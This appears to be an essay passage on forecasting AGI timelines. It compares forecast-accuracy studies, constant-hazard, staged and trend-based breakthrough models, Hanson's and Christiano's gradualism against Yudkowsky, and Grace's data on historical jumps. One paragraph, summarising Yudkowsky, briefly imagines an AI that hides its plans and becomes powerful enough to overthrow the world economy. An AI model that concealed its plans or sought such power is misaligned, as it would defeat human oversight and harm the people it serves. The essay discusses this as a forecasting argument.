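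Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a list of a hundred innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. This may be because computing power was already growing steadily, though that would not explain why forecasts of human-level AI from the same period were so poor.

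The largest of these studies with a published count is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) by Mullins, an engineer commissioned by Muehlhauser's employer. Mullins checked 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years. He counted a forecast with a single date as a success if its error was at most 30% of the expected wait, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by up to six years in either direction. Hsu's forecast for Go would succeed by that rule, while Hut's, Coulom's and Wright's would fail. Overall, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded, including 47 of the 128 about technology (37%).

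The main methods compared as follows:

| Method | Successes | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in numbers | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Describing a trend in words | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Experts appear to do very badly in the last row, but nearly all of those forecasts come from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, which may have been unusually bad or may have asked unusually hard questions. Mullins calculates that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. Muehlhauser finds that baseline unconvincing, and it is hard to say how often a guess should succeed when some questions are much easier than others.

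The experts' timing errors give Yudkowsky less support than they seem to. In the 19 expert forecasts for which Mullins could calculate an error, the event came about six years earlier than expected on average. But that average leaves out the many expert forecasts that were wrong because the event had still not happened.

Mullins found that, across all methods, forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, had found the same with a sample of 300 in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

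The two studies differ on whether distant forecasts are worse. Fye and colleagues found that they are, whereas Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond that. Mullins's scoring rule may be part of the reason, because it allows a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year forecast.

These studies support Yudkowsky's low opinion of long-range forecasts, including those by experts. They count against the idea that experts mostly err by expecting technology too late. They don't provide the 50% or the 80% in the example above, because they sample forecasts and record the outcomes, rather than sampling breakthroughs and recording what people had said beforehand. They don't follow the same experts over time, so they can't show whether opinion shifts as a breakthrough gets closer.

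### Three ways a breakthrough can arrive

Whether opinion *could* shift in time depends on how the breakthrough arrives. Imagine three technologies that are each expected to take fifty years.

For one of them, the hazard rate is a constant 2% a year. The median wait, the point at which success becomes as likely as not, is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 ≈ 34 years

The median forecast is still 34 years on the morning of the breakthrough, so even a calibrated forecaster gives no warning. The forecast still has some use because it includes an 18% chance of success within ten years, and Rabi thought 10% was enough to get excited about.

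Another technology needs five discoveries, one after the other, and everybody can see when each has been made. Each takes ten years on average, so the expected wait starts at fifty years and falls by ten with each discovery. Anyone who keeps count gets a good deal of warning, but the count gives no further warning during the last stage, when the expected wait stays at ten years until the final discovery is made.

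The third technology improves steadily towards a level that people know will be enough:

years left = (level needed − level now) / improvement per year

If success requires 100 points, the current level is 50 and it rises by one point a year, success is fifty years away. Two years before success, anybody who plots the points can see that it is two years away. Progress in Go roughly followed this pattern, although AlphaGo came somewhat ahead of the trend.

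A calibrated forecaster would say quite different things about the three technologies just before they arrived:

| | Expected wait at the start | Expected wait just before success | Chance of success within two years, just before it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of 2% a year | 50 years | 50 years | 4% |
| Five visible stages | 50 years | 10 years | 19% |
| Steady trend to a known level | 50 years | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

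The second and third technologies give a warning only if people know how many stages there are, or what level is needed. Suppose instead that nobody knows how many discoveries the second technology needs. In any year there is a 10% chance of a discovery, and each discovery has a 20% chance of being the last one needed. The chance of success each year is then

0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

This is the same constant chance as for the first technology. People see real progress about once a decade, but no discovery brings them closer to knowing when the technology will arrive. Yudkowsky describes AGI in much the same way, writing that after the next breakthrough we still won't know how many more we need. His view therefore allows for visible progress but requires that nobody can tell how much is left.

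The third technology also becomes unpredictable if people are wrong about the level the trend must reach. Moravec was nearly right about when supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second, but reaching that speed did not produce intelligence. The effect of such a mistake on a forecast depends on the speed of the trend. If the length of software task an AI can complete doubles every six months, starting from three hours in April 2026, it will reach a working month of 167 hours after about three years and a working year of 2,000 hours after less than five. Being wrong about the level by a factor of twelve would therefore shift the forecast by less than two years. If the length doubled every five years instead, the same mistake would shift it by about eighteen years.

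### Hanson and many small steps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this for more than a decade by the time of his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He frames the question as one of "lumpiness", meaning how much of the progress comes in a few large pieces.

Hanson doesn't expect AI to arrive all at once, but he agrees with Yudkowsky about what would follow if it did. If the average wait were two centuries, there would be a 1-in-200 chance of it arriving in any given year. He calls this half a percent "pretty high" and says people would have to work on the problem early because they could not know when they would need the answer.

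With many small steps, the lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out. If a technology needs n equal steps, each with its own constant chance of completion, the typical error in a forecast of the total time is the average time divided by √n. For a technology that takes fifty years on average, this gives:

| Steps | Typical error | Average length of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 50 years |
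| 5 | 22 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 5 years | 6 months |

Hanson suggests that if progress is less lumpy, AI might take "10% less or 10% more" time than expected, which is the variation a hundred steps would give. With progress that smooth, if the field is only halfway after seventy years, it is very unlikely to finish in the next five.

His evidence that progress comes in small steps is mostly from outside AI. Most innovation consists of many little improvements, with a larger one now and then. He remembers a series on the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total improvement. In academic research, the few most-cited papers get a fairly small share of all citations, and this pattern is the same in every field. He grants that AlphaGo was a jump, but thinks it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

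Citations are a weak measure of this because they record how much other researchers used an idea, and a single paper could supply the missing piece of a technology without being cited unusually often. The locomotives are better evidence, but they too concern improvements to a machine that already worked, whereas Wilbur Wright's remark about fifty years concerned getting a machine to work at all.

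Hanson's argument also depends on people knowing roughly how much work is left, since a hundred steps give no warning to someone who can't tell how many remain. He thinks longtime AI researchers can judge this, because they have seen how many different problems there are and can list the simplifications behind an impressive result. He prefers to ask them how far their own specialty has come in twenty years, rather than when AI will match people. From their answers he concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

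That estimate now looks much too long. In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience of AI say that the field was almost there. By November 2026 Hinton and Christiano had given their warnings in Toronto, although the typical expert still expected a longer wait. If experienced researchers are the best judges of how close the field is, as Hanson says, some of them are now giving the warning he thought would come. Progress since 2019 has also been too fast for forecasts based on the pace of the previous twenty years.

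Hanson also worried that if many people raise the alarm long before AI is dangerous, the public will learn to treat such concerns as scaremongering and ignore them later. The 2026 polls show little sign of that so far, since Americans have become more worried.

### Christiano and a world that is already changing

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as having taken over the case for gradual progress from Hanson. In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have very powerful AI, which companies will sell and which will change the world before anything better exists. But at the time he gave about a one in three chance that the change would be fast.

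Christiano turned this into a checkable forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year. The world economy has been growing by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. If Christiano is right, people will live through several years of faster growth than any in history before AI reaches its full power, and it will be obvious to non-experts that something is happening.

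Christiano thinks the cases of flight and human evolution are poor guides to this. The Wrights' machine had to become much better before it mattered to the economy, and by then an industry was working on it. There was little money in flight in 1903, so few people were looking for sudden advances. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so it is no surprise that they are nearly useless for human purposes. Companies are trying to make AI useful, and he expects them to succeed gradually.

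Yudkowsky replied in their 2021 debate that a small difference in a technology can make a huge difference in what it does. A reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only about an hour before one that could. The Wrights built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans would also behave quite differently from one that could hide all of them. He expects the world economy to stay on its usual path until an AI is powerful enough to overthrow it, partly because regulation and habit slow the use of weaker AI.

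The reactor is a better example for Yudkowsky's point about effects than for his point about warning. The number of neutrons changes abruptly as k passes 1, but Fermi's group had measured k for more than a year and knew which layer of graphite and uranium would bring it to that threshold. Their measurements had moved steadily towards it. The physics allowed anyone with those measurements to see the change coming, but the group kept them secret from the rest of the world.

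So far the economic evidence does not clearly favour either man. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined revenue of $100 billion a year in July 2026, far sooner than most forecasters expected, which fits Christiano's picture of useful AI spreading before AGI. But that revenue is only about a thousandth of world output, and AI has had little effect on overall growth. Christiano's forecast could still come true, since he did not say when the four years would begin. However, he lost his bet with Yudkowsky on the Olympiad, and he had said that losing would make him think a sudden takeoff more likely.

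A gradual takeoff also doesn't guarantee that people will prepare. Yudkowsky pointed out that Covid-19 came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments didn't build vaccine factories as fast as they could. Christiano's argument is about whether there will be visible warning signs, not whether people will act on them, though he and Grace are more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people will.

### Sudden jumps in older technologies

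*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. Grace and her colleagues extended each trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. Ten events, including the first big Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, each represented more than a hundred years of progress and clearly stood out from the earlier trend.

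About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but the researchers picked trends that looked likely to have them, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. Jumps worth more than a century accounted for about 14% of all the progress they measured. These results count against the view that technology always moves in small steps, and Grace found jumps more common than she had expected.

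Flight produced one of the ten jumps in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wrights' first machine didn't produce one in 1903. It could do about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record liner of 1909, so even if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes got steadily faster over the next sixteen years, and all of that progress counted towards the speed of Atlantic crossings at once when they could fly far enough.

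A similar jump came in 1957, when rockets first had the range to carry weapons between continents, and Grace thinks that someone could have foreseen it. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and a rocket has to be very fast to travel that far. A sudden jump on one measure can therefore come from smooth progress on another, and a person who watches the right measure may get years of notice.

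Once aeroplanes existed, their speed rose fairly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976. It came in 1956, when a British jet set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. But the records begin with the Wrights' flight, so they can't show whether that flight was itself a jump.

Nuclear weapons were a far bigger jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is about eleven more doublings. By this rough calculation, the bomb equalled more than 5,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

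But there was no clear jump in cost-effectiveness, because the first bombs were so expensive that they may have been no cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The MAUD Committee had also foreseen the bomb four years earlier, so the size of a jump is weak evidence of whether anyone foresaw it. Grace lists several features that might explain this jump, including a newly discovered source of energy, enormous spending and a critical mass below which nothing happens. She adds that the warning was short because physicists understood the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale.

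A less careful count gives a similar impression. In the comments under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a continuation of the 2021 debate, a reader reviewed the histories of fifty technologies and found plausible big jumps in twelve (24%), including aviation and nuclear technology. Other readers disputed some of the twelve, and one pointed out that the type of transistor on the list had no visible effect on the cost of computing when it was invented.

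Another reply was that 24% is the chance of a jump at *any* point in a technology's history, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about one particular point. If AI had ten major steps and a jump was equally likely at each, a 24% chance overall would mean about a 2.7% chance at the step to AGI. That is probably too low, since there are reasons to think a jump is more likely at general intelligence than at a random step. But the example shows that the overall rate can be very different from the chance of a jump at AGI.

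### Which of these AI resembles

No AI advance measured against a trend has been close to a century ahead of it. Only two of Grace's trends were about AI. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead in recognising images, although that trend was very short. AlphaGo was between one and a half and three and a half years early. The 2022 record on MATH came about three years earlier than forecasters had expected, which is a similar gap, though measured against forecasts instead of a trend.

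The surprises were much larger when measured against expert opinion. A Millennium problem was solved about 28 years before the typical AI researcher expected, and AI won at Go more than eighty years before Hut expected. Forecasters in both fields would have done well to follow Mullins's finding that trends predict better than expert judgement. On benchmarks, where everyone can see the score and it cannot exceed 100%, AI has often behaved like the technology with a steady trend and a known level, though the trend has sometimes steepened without warning.

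There was no trend to extrapolate for Millennium problems, because AI had never solved one before. To anyone outside the laboratory, the chance of a solution looks more like a constant, though progress on easier mathematics is a reason to raise it. Grace noticed that fast progress tends to continue after a jump. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation, but AI did solve the Riemann hypothesis two months after the Navier–Stokes problem.

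AGI has features of both. Many of the abilities it would need are improving along measurable trends, and some of those trends are steep enough that a large mistake about the level needed would shift a forecast by only a year or two. But general intelligence has no equivalent of k = 1, so a system could get the top score on every current benchmark and still lack a necessary ability that none of them measures.

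This helps to explain why well-informed people can agree about last year's results but disagree so much about the date of AGI. The chance of AGI within five years is about 10% if the chance each year is a constant 2%. It is about 41% if the field is in the last of five stages that take ten years each on average, and nearly 100% if a steady trend will reach the necessary level in four years. Somebody who weighted these three assumptions equally would say 50%. Somebody who trusted only one might sound complacent or alarmist to people who trusted another, even if they had all read the benchmarks correctly.

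The weaknesses that Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own research tasks could help distinguish these possibilities. If new models overcome these weaknesses and testers find no serious new ones, people will have some reason to think they can count those that remain. If testers keep finding new weaknesses as fast as the old ones disappear, Yudkowsky will have been right that nobody can count the remaining ones.
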